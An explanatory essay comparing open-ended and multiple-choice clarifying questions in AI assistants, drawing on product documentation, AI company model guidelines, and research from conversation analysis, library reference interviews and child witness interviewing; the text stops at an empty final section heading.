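# Open-ended and multiple-choice clarifying questions in AI assistants

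## What clarifying questions are and what forms they take

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks, before or during a task, to find out what the user wants. Assistants need these questions because people often write underspecified requests, which leave out something the assistant needs to know to do what the user wants. For example, a user who types "tidy up my photos folder" may want the assistant to sort the pictures by date, remove duplicates, or replace names like IMG_4032 with readable ones. Each of these is a reading, or possible meaning, of the request. The user may also want something nobody would think to list, such as a separate folder for photographed receipts needed for a tax return.

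Some interpretations of a request are more likely than others, and the mistakes they lead to vary in severity. If an assistant sorts files by date against the user's wishes, it can put them back, provided it kept a record of where they were. If it deletes the wrong copy of a wedding picture, it may be unable to recover it. The interpretations can also be combined, since many people would want the duplicates deleted first and then the rest sorted by date.

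An assistant that asks a clarifying question can list a few interpretations for the user to choose from, or it can ask the user to explain in their own words. Survey researchers debated the same choice for questionnaires decades before language models existed. The format affects how much the assistant learns and how much work the user has to do, and it may affect what the user ends up wanting.

### One request, five responses

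An assistant can respond to the photos request in at least these ways:

- It can guess. It sorts everything by year and month, either silently or with a note of its assumption ("I took this to mean sorting by date") that the user can correct.
- It can ask an open question, one with no listed answers, which the user answers in their own words: "What would you like the folder to look like when I'm done?"
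- It can ask a yes/no question about a single reading: "Shall I sort the photos by date?" A bare "no" rules out that reading and says nothing about the others.
- It can offer a menu, a question with a short list of answers: sort by date, remove duplicates, or rename the files.
- It can offer the same menu with a write-in option, an "Other" choice that lets the user type an answer of their own.

The user with the receipts is hard to serve with a menu, because none of the three listed readings is right and no plausible fourth or fifth would have been. A menu's coverage is the share of the valid readings, or of users' real intentions, that its options include. An open question has no coverage problem, but the user has to compose an answer. A write-in option is meant to avoid the problem while keeping the list.

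In an ordinary chat window, a menu works almost the same with or without a write-in option, because the user can ignore the list and type any answer. When the assistant shows its options as buttons on a card, the user can write in an answer only if the card has a text field.

Clarifying questions can also mix the two forms. OpenAI (2025) gives several examples in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In one, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband. The approved reply asks what the user is envisioning, suggests "sweet and romantic, funny, or a mix of both", and then asks about special memories. The reply can offer tones as options, but the question about memories has to be open-ended because the model has no way of knowing them.

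Another example is a request to book a business trip to London. In the approved reply, the assistant turns the request into a plan (non-stop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000) and asks for corrections before booking anything. This is a yes/no question that contains many assumptions. A quick "yes" would approve all of them, including the budget, which the user never mentioned.

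Some menus let the user choose several options, which suits the photos folder example because the possible readings of the request can be combined. Some menus mark one option as recommended.

### Settled and unsettled intentions

Two people can type "tidy up my photos folder" having decided different amounts about what they want. One already has in mind a folder for each year, with holidays kept separate, but did not say so. The other dislikes how the folder looks and has not yet decided what "tidy" would mean.

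When a user already knows what they want before the assistant asks, their answer to a clarifying question can be right or wrong, and a researcher can score the question by how well the answer matches what the user had in mind. A multiple-choice question that omits the user's intended meaning is a nuisance, but the user will usually notice the omission and can correct it if there is a write-in option and they are willing to type.

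An undecided person does not yet have a preference to match. Any preference they report may be a constructed preference, meaning one formed while they are being asked rather than one they already held. An open question may produce only "I don't know, just make it neat", which is honest but not much help. A multiple-choice question gives them something to think about, which may be exactly what they need, but it also limits what they consider. Someone who has just read three options about dates, duplicates and file names is less likely to realize that they really wanted a backup.

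If a user already knows what they want, the main concern with a multiple-choice question is whether the options include it. A user who is still deciding could be influenced by the options even when they cover the possibilities very well, and the natural test of success is whether the user is still happy with the choice after seeing the result.

Many users are probably in both states at once. Someone may be certain that the duplicates should go but never have considered whether two near-identical shots of the same sunset count as duplicates. An assistant can seldom tell this from the wording of the request. It can ask directly ("Do you have an arrangement in mind, or would you like suggestions?"), but the user then has one more question to answer.

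A passage in OpenAI's current Model Spec, published in October 2026, comes close to this distinction. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length. The passage allows the model to help users reflect, for instance on an angry email they might regret sending, but forbids it to treat its forecast of what a user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In the photos case, even if an assistant correctly predicted that most people settle on sorting by date, the undecided user would still not have chosen it.

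### How current products ask

Most products that give their assistants a special tool for asking clarifying questions build it around menus of answers. These tools have similar limits and differ mainly in how they handle free-text answers and skipped questions.

| Tool | Questions at a time | Options per question | Free text | Skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's AskUserQuestion | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 | The developer adds it | Depends on the developer's interface |
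| Glean | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 | "Something else" field on each question | Skip button, always available |
| LangChain's ask-user tool | One or more | No number given | A question type of its own, and "Other" on every menu | Only for questions the model marks as optional |

Anthropic's model Claude uses a tool called AskUserQuestion to ask the user questions in the middle of a task. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude writes the questions and the options, and the developer's application displays them and returns the user's selections. Work pauses until the user answers. These questions are especially common in plan mode, where Claude explores a codebase and asks about requirements before proposing a plan. For choices such as layouts or colour schemes, a developer can have Claude attach a visual mock-up to each option.

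Anthropic acknowledges in the same documentation that "Claude's predefined options won't always cover what users want". It advises developers to display an extra "Other" choice and send the user's own words back as the answer, so users can write in an answer only where a developer has built that option. Anthropic's sample program includes it and accepts either a number or typed text. The examples of typed text are "jquery", from a user who knows what they want but didn't find it among the options, and "i don't know", from a user who may not know what they want yet.

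The tool is also unavailable to subagents, the helper agents that Claude starts for parts of a larger job. A subagent that found the ambiguity while working through the photos would have to guess or pass the question back. The tool has no open question type, but Claude can still ask an open question in ordinary text by ending its turn and waiting for a reply.

Anthropic also separates clarifying questions from permission requests, which are yes/no questions about an action, such as deleting files. If a user wanted pictures sorted into folders by date and Claude asks to delete 300 pictures, the user will refuse. Unless the user gives a reason, Claude learns only that deletion was wrong.

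Glean, a company that sells an AI assistant for workplaces, shows its menus before the work starts. According to Glean's help page *Clarifying questions*, the assistant asks only when it is about to produce something substantial or take an action, not when the user is looking for a fact or a document. Glean's reason is that a follow-up message fixes a poor chat answer in seconds, whereas a presentation with the wrong framing wastes minutes. If users skip the questions, the assistant uses reasonable defaults.

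The example on that page is a request for a customer-ready presentation about an AI assistant. Glean responds by asking which narrative to build it around, with "Glean-first", "Platform-first" and "Use-case-first" among the options, and then asks about audience and depth. Many people who request a slide deck will not have thought about its narrative in those terms. For them, the card also introduces the choice, and the Skip button lets them leave it to Glean.

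LangChain, which makes a widely used framework for building applications on language models, has a tool that lets the model choose the form of each question from free text, a menu that allows one answer, or a menu that allows several. The tool's instructions encourage the model to ask about ambiguous requirements, to let the user choose between valid approaches and to confirm a plan before carrying it out. They discourage questions that the model can answer from context, that hardly affect the outcome, or that ask for a simple yes/no confirmation, where the model should "just proceed with your best judgment". That advice makes sense for "Shall I start?", but it also covers "Shall I delete the duplicates?", where proceeding without an answer looks risky.

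Google has been testing menus in search, the setting where Glean avoids them. In September, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode More Query Expansion Options* that AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, was testing follow-up questions with several selectable answers. By the end of November, the tests had moved on to a format like a multiple-choice questionnaire (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Follow-Up Questionnaire Style*). These are tests that users spotted, so the format may change or disappear.

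### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about asking

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI presents asking a question as one of several ways to handle a gap in a request. The model can also state an assumption, make an informed guess, take a safe and conservative action, or answer and mention what further information would help. It should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and look for the missing information itself before asking the user. With the photos folder, this means opening it first. If half the files are exact copies, one reading of the request becomes much more plausible without any effort from the user.

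OpenAI's default favours acting over asking. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant a different Rochester. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model asks "New York or Minnesota?" instead. But if a user asks for the Giants' roster, the model should ask whether they mean the San Francisco, New York or Yomiuri team, or give a comprehensive answer, unless its memory shows which team they follow. OpenAI does not explain why the cases differ, but it is probably because users are much more likely to mean Rochester, New York, than the one in Minnesota, while a guess among the Giants would often be wrong.

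OpenAI wants more caution when a mistake would be hard to undo. In its example of a misunderstood task, which resembles the photos request, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. In a similar case about email, the approved reply offers to archive old promotions instead of deleting them and to show the user a list before unsubscribing from anything, then asks whether that sounds good. An assistant could likewise move suspected duplicate photos to a holding folder. A safe first step like this makes a wrong guess less harmful, so the assistant has less need to ask.

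OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as models that "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that in unclear, sensitive or costly cases the model should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently. One example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when the bank details on a bill have changed. Mowshowitz adds that the model should cover several readings in its answer where it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives.

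Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the earlier examples are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. However, OpenAI moved the rules on side effects, which included the email example, from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

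There is much less guidance on the form of the question. The section on clarifying questions in the October 2025 edition has no rule about form, only examples that happen to differ. The Giants example offers a menu, while the Valentine's card example asks an open question with suggestions. Cornelißen's summary of the 2026 text doesn't mention form either. Since OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules in the same rewrite, a new rule about question formats would be surprising.

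Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution for Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents it as a detailed account of the values and behaviour the company hopes for, with the reasons for them, and as a crucial part of Claude's training. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The concrete limits on how Claude asks questions are in the software, where any question sent through AskUserQuestion must be a menu. LangChain's tool lets the model choose between free text and a menu, but its instructions contain no advice on how to choose.

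## The case for offering a few options

In *Follow-up questions* (2025), a page of its Cloudscape design guidelines, Amazon Web Services recommends predefined choices when an assistant needs to clarify what a user wants. The assistant should ask its questions one at a time in a closable box above the chat field. Developers should avoid making users write a reply "when predefined choices or structured inputs can capture the same information more efficiently".

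An earlier version of the Cloudscape page recommended open-ended text for the same purpose, because it helps gather details about the user's situation. In its example, someone wants to cut the cost of servers in several regions, and the assistant asks about their main goal and any constraints, with sample answers in brackets. Amazon gives no reason for the change, but interface designers have several arguments for offering options.

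### Recognizing an answer and composing one

Most people find it easier to recognize something than to recall it. Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use software, says this is why multiple-choice questions are easier than open-ended ones. GroupLab's *Minimize User Memory Load*, a University of Calgary course page, favours menus and icons over typed commands for the same reason. It adds that changing something the computer displays is easier than producing it from scratch.

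Chat assistants brought back some of the difficulty that menus had removed, because a chat box accepts any text instead of displaying everything it can do, as a cash machine does. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023), a paper on language-model interface design, attributes users' struggles to this lack of structure or convention for making a request.

The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen argued in *The Articulation Barrier* (2023) that prompting an AI requires writing skills that half the population of rich countries lacks. On his website, UX Tigers, he describes "low-articulation users", who may know exactly what they want but struggle to put it in writing. He notes that even good readers find it harder to write a new description than to understand an existing one.

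Nielsen's argument is about whole prompts, and a clarifying question usually asks for much less. "One folder for each year" is a complete answer to "What would you like the folder to look like when I'm done?", and most people could type it. The barrier matters more when the answer is hard to put into words, as with the style of an illustration. A user who can't describe the style they have in mind may immediately pick it out of four pictures.

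How the assistant displays the options also matters. When it lists them in ordinary text, users have to read them, remember them and type one back. Newsly's *The Most Exciting Development in GenUI* (2026), a repost of the opening of a Nielsen Norman Group article by Moran, welcomes the buttons and checkboxes that chat assistants now generate because they leave users less to type and remember. According to the lecture slides *AI Interface Design*, Moran judged Claude's question cards "substantially faster and easier" than follow-up questions in plain text.

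That comparison is between two ways of showing a list, so it doesn't settle whether a list works better than an open question. The argument from recognition also holds only if the user has an answer in mind and the list contains it. The user with the receipts wouldn't find their answer on the photos menu. An undecided user has no answer to recognize, so the case for offering them a menu depends on what they can learn from the options.

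### What the user learns from the list

A list of options shows the user what the assistant can do and how it has understood the request. The photos menu shows that the assistant can find duplicates, which the user may not have known, and that it took "tidy" to mean arranging the files. A user who meant straightening and cropping the pictures can see the misunderstanding before any work starts.

Google's *Questions*, part of the company's guidance for designers of conversational assistants, places questions on a scale from wide to narrow focus, according to the range of replies they invite. It recommends narrow questions when the subject is complex or unfamiliar, or when the options are limited or unclear. Such questions are easy to answer and make it obvious what the user can say.

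Google calls narrow questions critical after an error, when context does not resolve an ambiguity, and before an action that could have serious consequences if done wrong or would be hard to undo. In one of its examples, a user makes an ambiguous request for flowers. Google wants the assistant to ask a narrow question, and would accept a guess of pink roses only if the user had ordered them for their mother before.

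Google also says that narrow questions may be longer and can feel limiting, robotic and tedious, "like many automated phone systems". It says wide questions let people answer naturally, leave them feeling in control and provide the "best insight into what users want". This is a large concession, because the purpose of a clarifying question is to find out what users want. But wide questions can also put people on the spot, leave them unsure which answers the assistant supports, and lead them to expect more than the assistant can deliver. Google therefore recommends them only for subjects that the user knows well.

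Some of this advice is dated because Google was writing for assistants that could do only a fixed set of things. It tells designers not to ask a question unless they are prepared to handle the answer. If users keep giving unexpected replies, designers can add synonyms, build a new path through the conversation or narrow the question. A language model can make some sense of almost any reply, so designers have much less need to keep users on a prepared path. But this doesn't help users who freeze when asked an open question. Users may also be less sure than before of what an assistant can do, because it can do so much more.

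Options can also bring up things the user had not considered. In September 2026, UX Tigers summarized a study of CogChat, an experimental chat system for designers that asks questions with two or three suggested answers. Some questions clarify a vague term, such as whether an "earthy tone" means terracotta, olive or sand. Others introduce related concepts that the designer has not mentioned.

Nine professional designers answered 70% of CogChat's questions, which came with suggested answers, compared with 17% of the generic follow-up questions from an ordinary chat assistant. They also finished in fewer turns and less time. The result is encouraging for suggested answers, but they can explain only part of the difference. CogChat also kept a map of the concepts in the project and let designers check how it interpreted each word. Its questions were probably better too, so designers might have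 answered many of them without suggestions.

### A reply that needs no interpreting

When a user picks "Remove duplicates" from a menu, the assistant receives a phrase it wrote itself. But Anthropic also lets developers build a question card that the user can dismiss to type a general reply. Claude then receives that reply instead of the list of answers, and has to work out which of its questions the reply settles.

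Free-text answers can be hard to interpret. A user might answer the open question about the photos with "by trip, mostly, but leave the work stuff". The assistant then has to decide what counts as a trip, which photos are work-related, and how many exceptions "mostly" allows, and it may have to ask again.

A menu shifts the work of interpretation to the user, who has to guess what the assistant means by each option. Someone who picks "Remove duplicates" may mean only exact copies, while the assistant plans to delete near-identical photos of the same sunset too. The answer looks clear, but the user and the assistant understand it differently. A longer label, such as "Delete exact copies only", would prevent this but give the user more to read.

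### How people ask each other

People face a similar choice when they fail to catch or follow what someone has said. Linguists call it other-initiated repair when the listener signals the problem and the speaker fixes it. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, a study of Vietnamese conversation, recounts that Schegloff and colleagues distinguished five common ways of signalling the problem in English. A listener can say "huh?" or "what?", use a more specific question word such as "who?", repeat part of what the speaker said with a question word, repeat part of it without one, or offer a guess at the meaning.

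*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared how people repair communication problems in 12 languages from eight language families, including Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of informal conversation between family and friends, about four hours per language, it found 2,053 repairs, or one every 1.4 minutes. Three kinds of signal that something needed repair accounted for 92% of cases on average.

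| Kind of repair | Example | Speaker's usual response | Average length of the signal, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Repeats what they said | 3.7 |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | Repeats or clarifies that part | 10.4 |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | Confirms the guess | 13.0 |

A listener who offers a guess takes on more of the effort of clearing up a misunderstanding, because the speaker often has to say only "yeah". Dingemanse and colleagues found that people mostly make open requests such as "huh?" when they have little choice, whereas a selfish listener would make them every time. They estimated the probability of an open request at 78% when noise interfered with the speaker's words, 76% when people talked over each other or the listener was busy with something else, and 39% when none of these problems was present. When a first "huh?" failed to solve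 the problem, the chance that the next attempt was also an open request was only about 17%.

The researchers conclude from this pattern that people choose the most specific signal they can. The listener's share of the effort grows as the signal becomes more specific, which keeps the two people's combined effort low. On average, the signal and the fix together are about as long as the remark they repair. The team hoped the findings would help computers behave more like people when they don't understand spoken instructions, according to *Universal patterns for the "repair" of human communication discovered* (2015), a press release from the Max Planck Society.

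Advocates of offering options can reasonably argue that whoever failed to understand should do as much of the work of clarifying as they can. If an assistant has worked out three plausible readings of a request, it should share them so that the user doesn't have to explain the request from scratch.

The study gives less support to menus than to specific questions in general, though. A restricted offer contains one guess, so its nearest equivalent is a yes/no question such as "Shall I sort the photos by date?" An open question from an assistant is also usually much more specific than "huh?" Asking what the folder should look like at the end is a restricted request, because it shows that the assistant has understood everything except the desired result. The study's main statistical test compared "huh?" with the two restricted kinds combined, so it provides little evidence about whether people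 would rather offer a guess than ask "who?"

The closer human parallel to a menu is the question "X or Y?" Drake's *Alternative questions and their responses in English interaction* collects 75 of these from everyday American conversations, nearly all with two or three alternatives. In 35 cases the speaker used the question to start a repair, so offering more than one guess is a normal way to clear up a misunderstanding. Drake analysed the other 40, which asked for new information, and found that people confirmed the first or the second alternative with equal ease. Some answered with a third of their own, which a card without a text field would not allow.

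Drake also describes research by Svennevig on official encounters in Norway between native and non-native speakers. The native speakers often began with an open question, then reworded it with candidate answers to help when the other person found it difficult. Google similarly advises narrowing the question after an error.

A well-written menu of options from an assistant is also weaker evidence of understanding than a human listener's guess. A friend who asks "She had a boy?" has normally caught most of the sentence and knows the people involved. A friend who has caught nothing says "huh?", so the speaker can tell the difference. A language model can write three fluent options for almost any request, however little it knows about the user. An assistant also can't count on the cooperation that Dingemanse and colleagues saw between friends and relatives talking face to face. *Conversational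 repairs on Reddit* found that people on the discussion site often start repairs that nobody completes.

### What has to be true for a menu to help

The first requirement is that the options cover the answers a user might give. Amazon's rule applies only where the choices "can capture the same information" as free text, and the assistant has to judge whether they can before the user answers. If it judges wrongly, it may never find out, because it can't tell a user who settled for the nearest option from one who got what they wanted.

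The options also must not distort the user's choice. This complicates the argument that menus help by suggesting new possibilities, because a suggestion works by changing what the user thinks about. Seeing "Remove duplicates" helps a user who then remembers that the folder is full of them. Another user may pick "Sort by date" only because it came first or was labeled "recommended". Both give the assistant the same kind of answer, so separating the two effects requires an experiment that varies the list, as survey researchers have done.

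Finally, the menu has to save the user effort overall, and whether it does needs to be measured. Reading is usually easier than writing, but a single call to Claude's tool can show the user up to four questions with four options each. Reading and comparing sixteen options could easily take longer than typing "just put them in folders by year". Longer lists are more likely to include the answer the user wants, but they also take more reading.

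## The case for asking an open question

An open question lets the user give an answer that the assistant could not have listed. For example, if the assistant asks what the finished folder should look like, the user can mention receipts that the assistant didn't know about.

People who answer in their own words tend to start with whatever is foremost in their minds. Survey researchers have studied this tendency by asking the same question in open and multiple-choice form. Someone who writes "get rid of the doubles, and I suppose put the rest in some sort of order" cares about duplicates and is lukewarm about order. If the same person ticked both options on a menu, the assistant couldn't tell which mattered more.

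People often add a reason when they answer an open question. A click on "Sort by trip" settles only the sorting, but "By trip, so my mother can find the holidays" also helps with questions the assistant hasn't asked yet. The folder names should mean something to the mother, for example, and she probably won't want to dig through five levels of subfolders.

An open question can also keep the assistant's ideas out of the user's answer. Reference librarians and people who interview child witnesses have long worried about suggesting answers, and both professions teach their members to start with open questions.

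### Neutral questions at the library desk

What people first ask a reference librarian for is often not quite what they need. In *Neutral questioning*, Dervin and Dewdney (1986) proposed a method for librarians to find out what a person needs, based on a 13-year study of how people look for information. They saw the search as an attempt to make sense of something. A person in some situation runs into a gap in what they know and hopes to use information to get past it. A neutral question is about the situation, the gap or how the person hopes to use the information.

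Lin (2010), in *Neutral Questioning*, reviews the method and reprints Dervin and Dewdney's sample questions, which include these:

- **Situation:** "Tell me how this problem arose." "What happens that got you stopped?"
- **Gap:** "What would you like to know about X?" "What are you trying to understand?"
- **Use:** "How are you planning to use this information?" "How will this help you?"

These are all open questions, but many open questions are not neutral. Lin imagines a reader who has heard a piece of music and wants to know about its composer. The question "What school of music does the composer belong to?" is open, but the reader can't answer it. The reader could easily answer "How did you come across the piece?" because it asks about their own experience.

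Closed questions could make things worse for the same reader. The librarian might ask whether the composer is famous, Taiwanese or foreign, classical or pop, and whether the reader would like an encyclopedia or a directory. Lin describes how a reader may feel ignorant, decide they should have done more homework and give up. Closed questions also reflect the librarian's assumptions. A librarian who asks "books or journals?" assumes that the format matters, probably because the library shelves them separately. An assistant's menu can have the same bias. It may offer dates, duplicates and file names because software handles them easily.

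*Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007) quotes Dervin and Dewdney's description of open questions as "invitations to talk". A closed question "always restricts the freedom of the user's response". But one of the paper's examples of a closed question, from a library chat service, is "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?" New Jersey has representatives in its state capital, Trenton, and in Congress, so the restriction probably did the user no harm. The objection to closed questions is strongest when the librarian doesn't know the possible answers.

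Lin retells an exchange in which a reader asks a librarian for material on earthquakes. When the librarian asks how the material would help, the reader says it would show whether China has ever had an earthquake. That is still not much to search with, so the librarian asks how knowing this would help. The reader explains that they have to write a report on a natural disaster in some country, and can't write it if China has had no earthquakes.

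After two questions, the librarian knows that the reader needs one well-documented disaster, and that a flood might do just as well. A multiple-choice question based on the original request would probably have offered the causes of earthquakes, ways of measuring them and some famous examples. The reader could have picked one of these and gone home with the wrong book.

The same kind of question would suit the photos folder. An assistant could ask "What made you want to tidy it now?", "What can't you find at the moment?" or "What will you use the folder for?" Someone who has never thought about how to organize files could answer all three, and would probably mention the tax return in answering the first.

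Open questions need some care in their wording. Librarians are often told not to ask "Why do you want this information?", because readers may find it irrelevant or even hostile. *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview* (Dewdney and Michell, 1997) recommends giving the question context or asking a neutral question instead. Lin suggests dealing with the topic first, explaining the purpose of the question and phrasing it indirectly. An assistant that asked "Why do you want to tidy your photos?" would sound nosy. It could instead say "If you tell me what you'll use the folder for, I can arrange it to suit", which asks for the same information and explains why it matters.

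### How well the method works in libraries

Librarians who took Dervin and Dewdney's training objected that neutral questions felt unnatural, were useful only with plainly confused readers, seemed to pry, took too long, and could uncover needs that nobody could meet. According to Lin, supporters of the method accept that it requires a change of attitude and that some needs cannot be met. They answer the complaint about time by saying that a better interview prevents fruitless searches. This argument is strongest for an assistant that is about to start a long task or delete something.

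Lin also discusses a more basic objection from Wilson, who argued in 1986 that librarians should answer the question as asked and treat all readers alike. Lin reads Wilson as doubting whether librarians can tell which readers need a longer interview. Assistants face the same difficulty, since a request that sounds clear, like the one about earthquakes, may most need a clarifying question.

The main experiment on neutral questioning is Dewdney's doctoral study of 24 librarians in three large public libraries. Eight learned neutral questioning, eight learned general communication skills (mainly asking open questions), and eight had no training. Dewdney recorded 332 interviews and collected questionnaires from 236 readers. Readers got more helpful answers from the librarians trained in neutral questioning than from either other group. If the training caused the difference, what the librarians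 asked about mattered more than whether their questions were open.

However, Lin points out that these librarians' answers were not clearly more helpful after the training than before it, so something else may explain their lead. There is better evidence that the training led them to ask more open questions and made them less likely to jump to conclusions about what a reader needed.

*Reference Interview Strategies in Virtual ("Chat") Reference* (Pellegrino, 2004) tested open questions in a setting closer to an AI assistant, the chat service at North Carolina State University's libraries. It compared transcripts of interviews in which the librarian asked an open question with those without one, and found no correlation between open questions and success.

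The lack of a clear benefit in Pellegrino's study is a gap in the case for open questions. But a small benefit would have been hard to detect, because most users seemed satisfied whatever the librarian did. Librarians may also have saved open questions for the harder requests, which would hide a benefit. Pellegrino counted neutral questions together with all other open questions because they were difficult to tell apart in practice, so the study can't show whether neutral questions do better. Pellegrino cites earlier research by Auster and Lawton, who found that people learned more and were more satisfied when librarians asked open questions during search interviews.

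Librarians mostly ask closed questions. Lin reports that Lynch studied 336 interviews in four public libraries in the 1970s and classed 90% of the librarians' questions as closed and only 8% as clearly open. This may not work well enough, because librarians seldom ask what readers want the information for, even though readers often bring it up. In a study by Nordlie that Lin also describes, about 30% of what readers said concerned their purpose or how they would use the information, compared with only 6% of what librarians asked.

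### Why interviewers of children leave options until last

A person who interviews a child about possible abuse usually doesn't know what happened. Any option they offer is a guess, and the child may adopt it. Many interviewers therefore use the NICHD Protocol, from the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development.

Interviewers who follow it begin with open invitations, such as "tell me about that time". They then ask to hear more about something the child has mentioned, and go on to direct questions beginning with words like "which". According to *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, they offer options only if they need to resolve something unclear or contradictory, and then return to an open prompt such as "tell me more about that". Introducing a detail that the child hasn't mentioned counts as an interviewer error.

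Researchers can't usually check what children say in real cases, because nobody recorded the event. In *Preserving the Past*, Brown, Lewis and Lamb (2015) staged an event so they could check children's accounts of it. Research assistants ran a 45- to 60-minute safety lesson in schools in northwest England, in which children spotted hazards, learned to treat a small cut and tied a bandage. Halfway through, two of the adults had a scripted argument. The team filmed the activities and compiled a checklist of 311 details for marking the children's accounts.

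The study covered 194 children aged 4 to 12. Some had mild or moderate intellectual disabilities, and the others were typically developing and matched them in age or mental age. All had an interview six months after the lesson, and about half also had one a week after it. The table gives the range of group averages at six months.

| Prompt | Example | Share of all details reported | Accuracy of those details |
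|---|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | "Tell me about that time" | 15–33% | 88–95% |
| Cued invitation | "Tell me more about choosing the plaster" | 15–33% | 76–84% |
| Direct question | "Which plaster did you choose?" | 25–39% | 63–73% |
| Option-posing question, including yes/no | "Did you or your partner go first?" | 7–19% | 50–63% |

Answers became less accurate at each step as the interviewer put more information into the question. This held in every group, including typically developing children aged 7 to 12, whose answers to option-posing questions were only about 55% accurate.

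The form of the question can't account for the whole difference. Interviewers offered options late, after the child had reported the easy parts, and used them for the harder details. A child answering an open invitation can also leave out anything they are unsure of, whereas "Did you or your partner go first?" invites a guess. This last point still favours open questions, because a user with no view on folder layouts will likewise choose one from a menu, and the assistant will treat that choice as a preference.

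An assistant that stopped listing options would also gain less than the gap between open invitations and option-posing questions suggests. "How should I name the files?" is open because it lists no answers, but it is much closer to a direct question like "Which plaster did you choose?" than to an invitation like "Tell me about that time". Brown and colleagues' direct questions did only moderately better than their option-posing ones. To get the full benefit, an assistant would have to ask something as broad as "Tell me about this folder and what you need from it."

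An open question can still be leading. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *Investigative interviewing*, open questions that assume something the person hasn't mentioned are among the most harmful questions, while other open questions produce the least error. "What happened when the phone rang?" is fine if the witness has already mentioned a phone call, but otherwise it suggests that there was one. "How would you like the date folders named?" also assumes something, that the user wants date folders, and this is harder to spot than it would be on a menu that offers sorting by date as one of several choices.

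### From memories to preferences

A defender of multiple-choice questions can reply that none of these accuracy figures concern preferences. Researchers can check a film to see whether the child or the partner went first, but they have no such record of what a user wants.

The comparison with witnesses partly works if the user had decided what they wanted before the assistant asked, because their answer can then be accurate or inaccurate. But describing a current wish is easier than recalling a lesson from six months ago. Children also tend to go along with adults, while an adult using software has less reason to accept a bad option out of politeness. The loss of accuracy from a multiple-choice question is therefore likely to be far smaller than in the interviews, at least if the user can reject all the options.

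The reason for asking the open question first carries over better. An assistant can still show a menu after an open question, but once the user has seen the menu, it can no longer find out what they would have said without it.

The comparison does not hold for an undecided user, who has no preference to report yet. Such a user may make up an answer to an open question from whatever annoyed them last, such as a blurry picture they saw that morning, and be no happier with the result than if they had picked from a list.

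Libraries offer a closer parallel because librarians often meet people who don't yet know what they want. Lin draws on Taylor's 1968 account of reference work, in which a need develops from a vague awareness into something a person can put into words, and then into terms that suit the library's system. In the early stages, people may be unable to answer an open question without some guidance. Ross and colleagues advise librarians against adding examples, as in "What would you like to know about antique dolls? Prices?", because the example can turn an open question into a closed one. Lin accepts this risk but thinks people at an early stage sometimes need the help.

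Neutral questions, probably the most useful technique an assistant could borrow from librarians, avoid part of this difficulty. A person who has no idea how they want their photos arranged still knows that they spent twenty minutes looking for a receipt last night. The assistant can use that to work out a suitable arrangement and propose it.

Asking an open question requires the assistant to have some of a librarian's skill. In the earthquake exchange, the librarian had to notice that the first answer was not yet useful and ask a second question. An assistant that acted on the first answer would have returned a list of Chinese earthquakes. A librarian at a desk can also see the reader hesitate, whereas an assistant can read each word of a reply correctly and still miss what the user is trying to accomplish.

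### Getting a usable answer

The case for open questions depends on people being able to say what they want. Interviews with very young children give some reason for optimism. *Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations*, a national study of preschool-aged abuse victims, found that nearly 70% of answers to general invitations gave relevant details about the events under investigation. The figure was 83% for invitations that picked up on something the child had already said. The study measured whether the answers were relevant but couldn't check whether they were true, because these were real cases.

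If a four-year-old can answer "tell me what happened", most adults can presumably explain what they need a folder for. But describing an event is easier than describing a result that doesn't exist yet. The children's answers are therefore weak evidence that open questions work for users who can recognize an illustration style but can't name it. Nielsen's articulation barrier is highest for these users.

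People may answer open questions in more detail if they practise on them first. In *Narrative Practice in Investigative Interviews of Individuals With Intellectual Disability*, interviewers gave people a warm-up before asking about an event. Participants with intellectual disabilities who practised on open questions later gave an average of 42 accurate details in response to open questions, compared with 25 for those who practised on specific questions. The number varied so much from person to person that the difference is only suggestive.

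Open questions also require people to make an effort to answer. Brown and colleagues' interviewers built rapport, explained that "don't know" was an acceptable answer, asked the children to correct any mistakes, and kept going until the child had nothing more to add. An assistant's user may be busy with something else and type "whatever you think is best", and we can't infer how users rate open questions from how much a patient interviewer can learn by asking them. Even then, the children with moderate disabilities and the younger typically developing children gave more of their details in response to direct questions than to open invitations. A short answer to an open question can easily leave out something important. For example, a user who asks for folders by year may not mention duplicates because they haven't thought of them.

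Finally, the assistant has to understand the answer. Librarians guard against mistakes by repeating the request in their own words. In an example from Radford and Connaway, a librarian asked whether a chat user meant the John Stevens who was chief engineer of the Panama Canal, and the user replied that they meant John Stevens III, the father of American railroads. An assistant can check its understanding of an open answer the same way ("So one folder per trip, and I leave anything from work where it is?"), but the user then has to answer a second, closed question.

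## The case for combining the two forms or showing several answers

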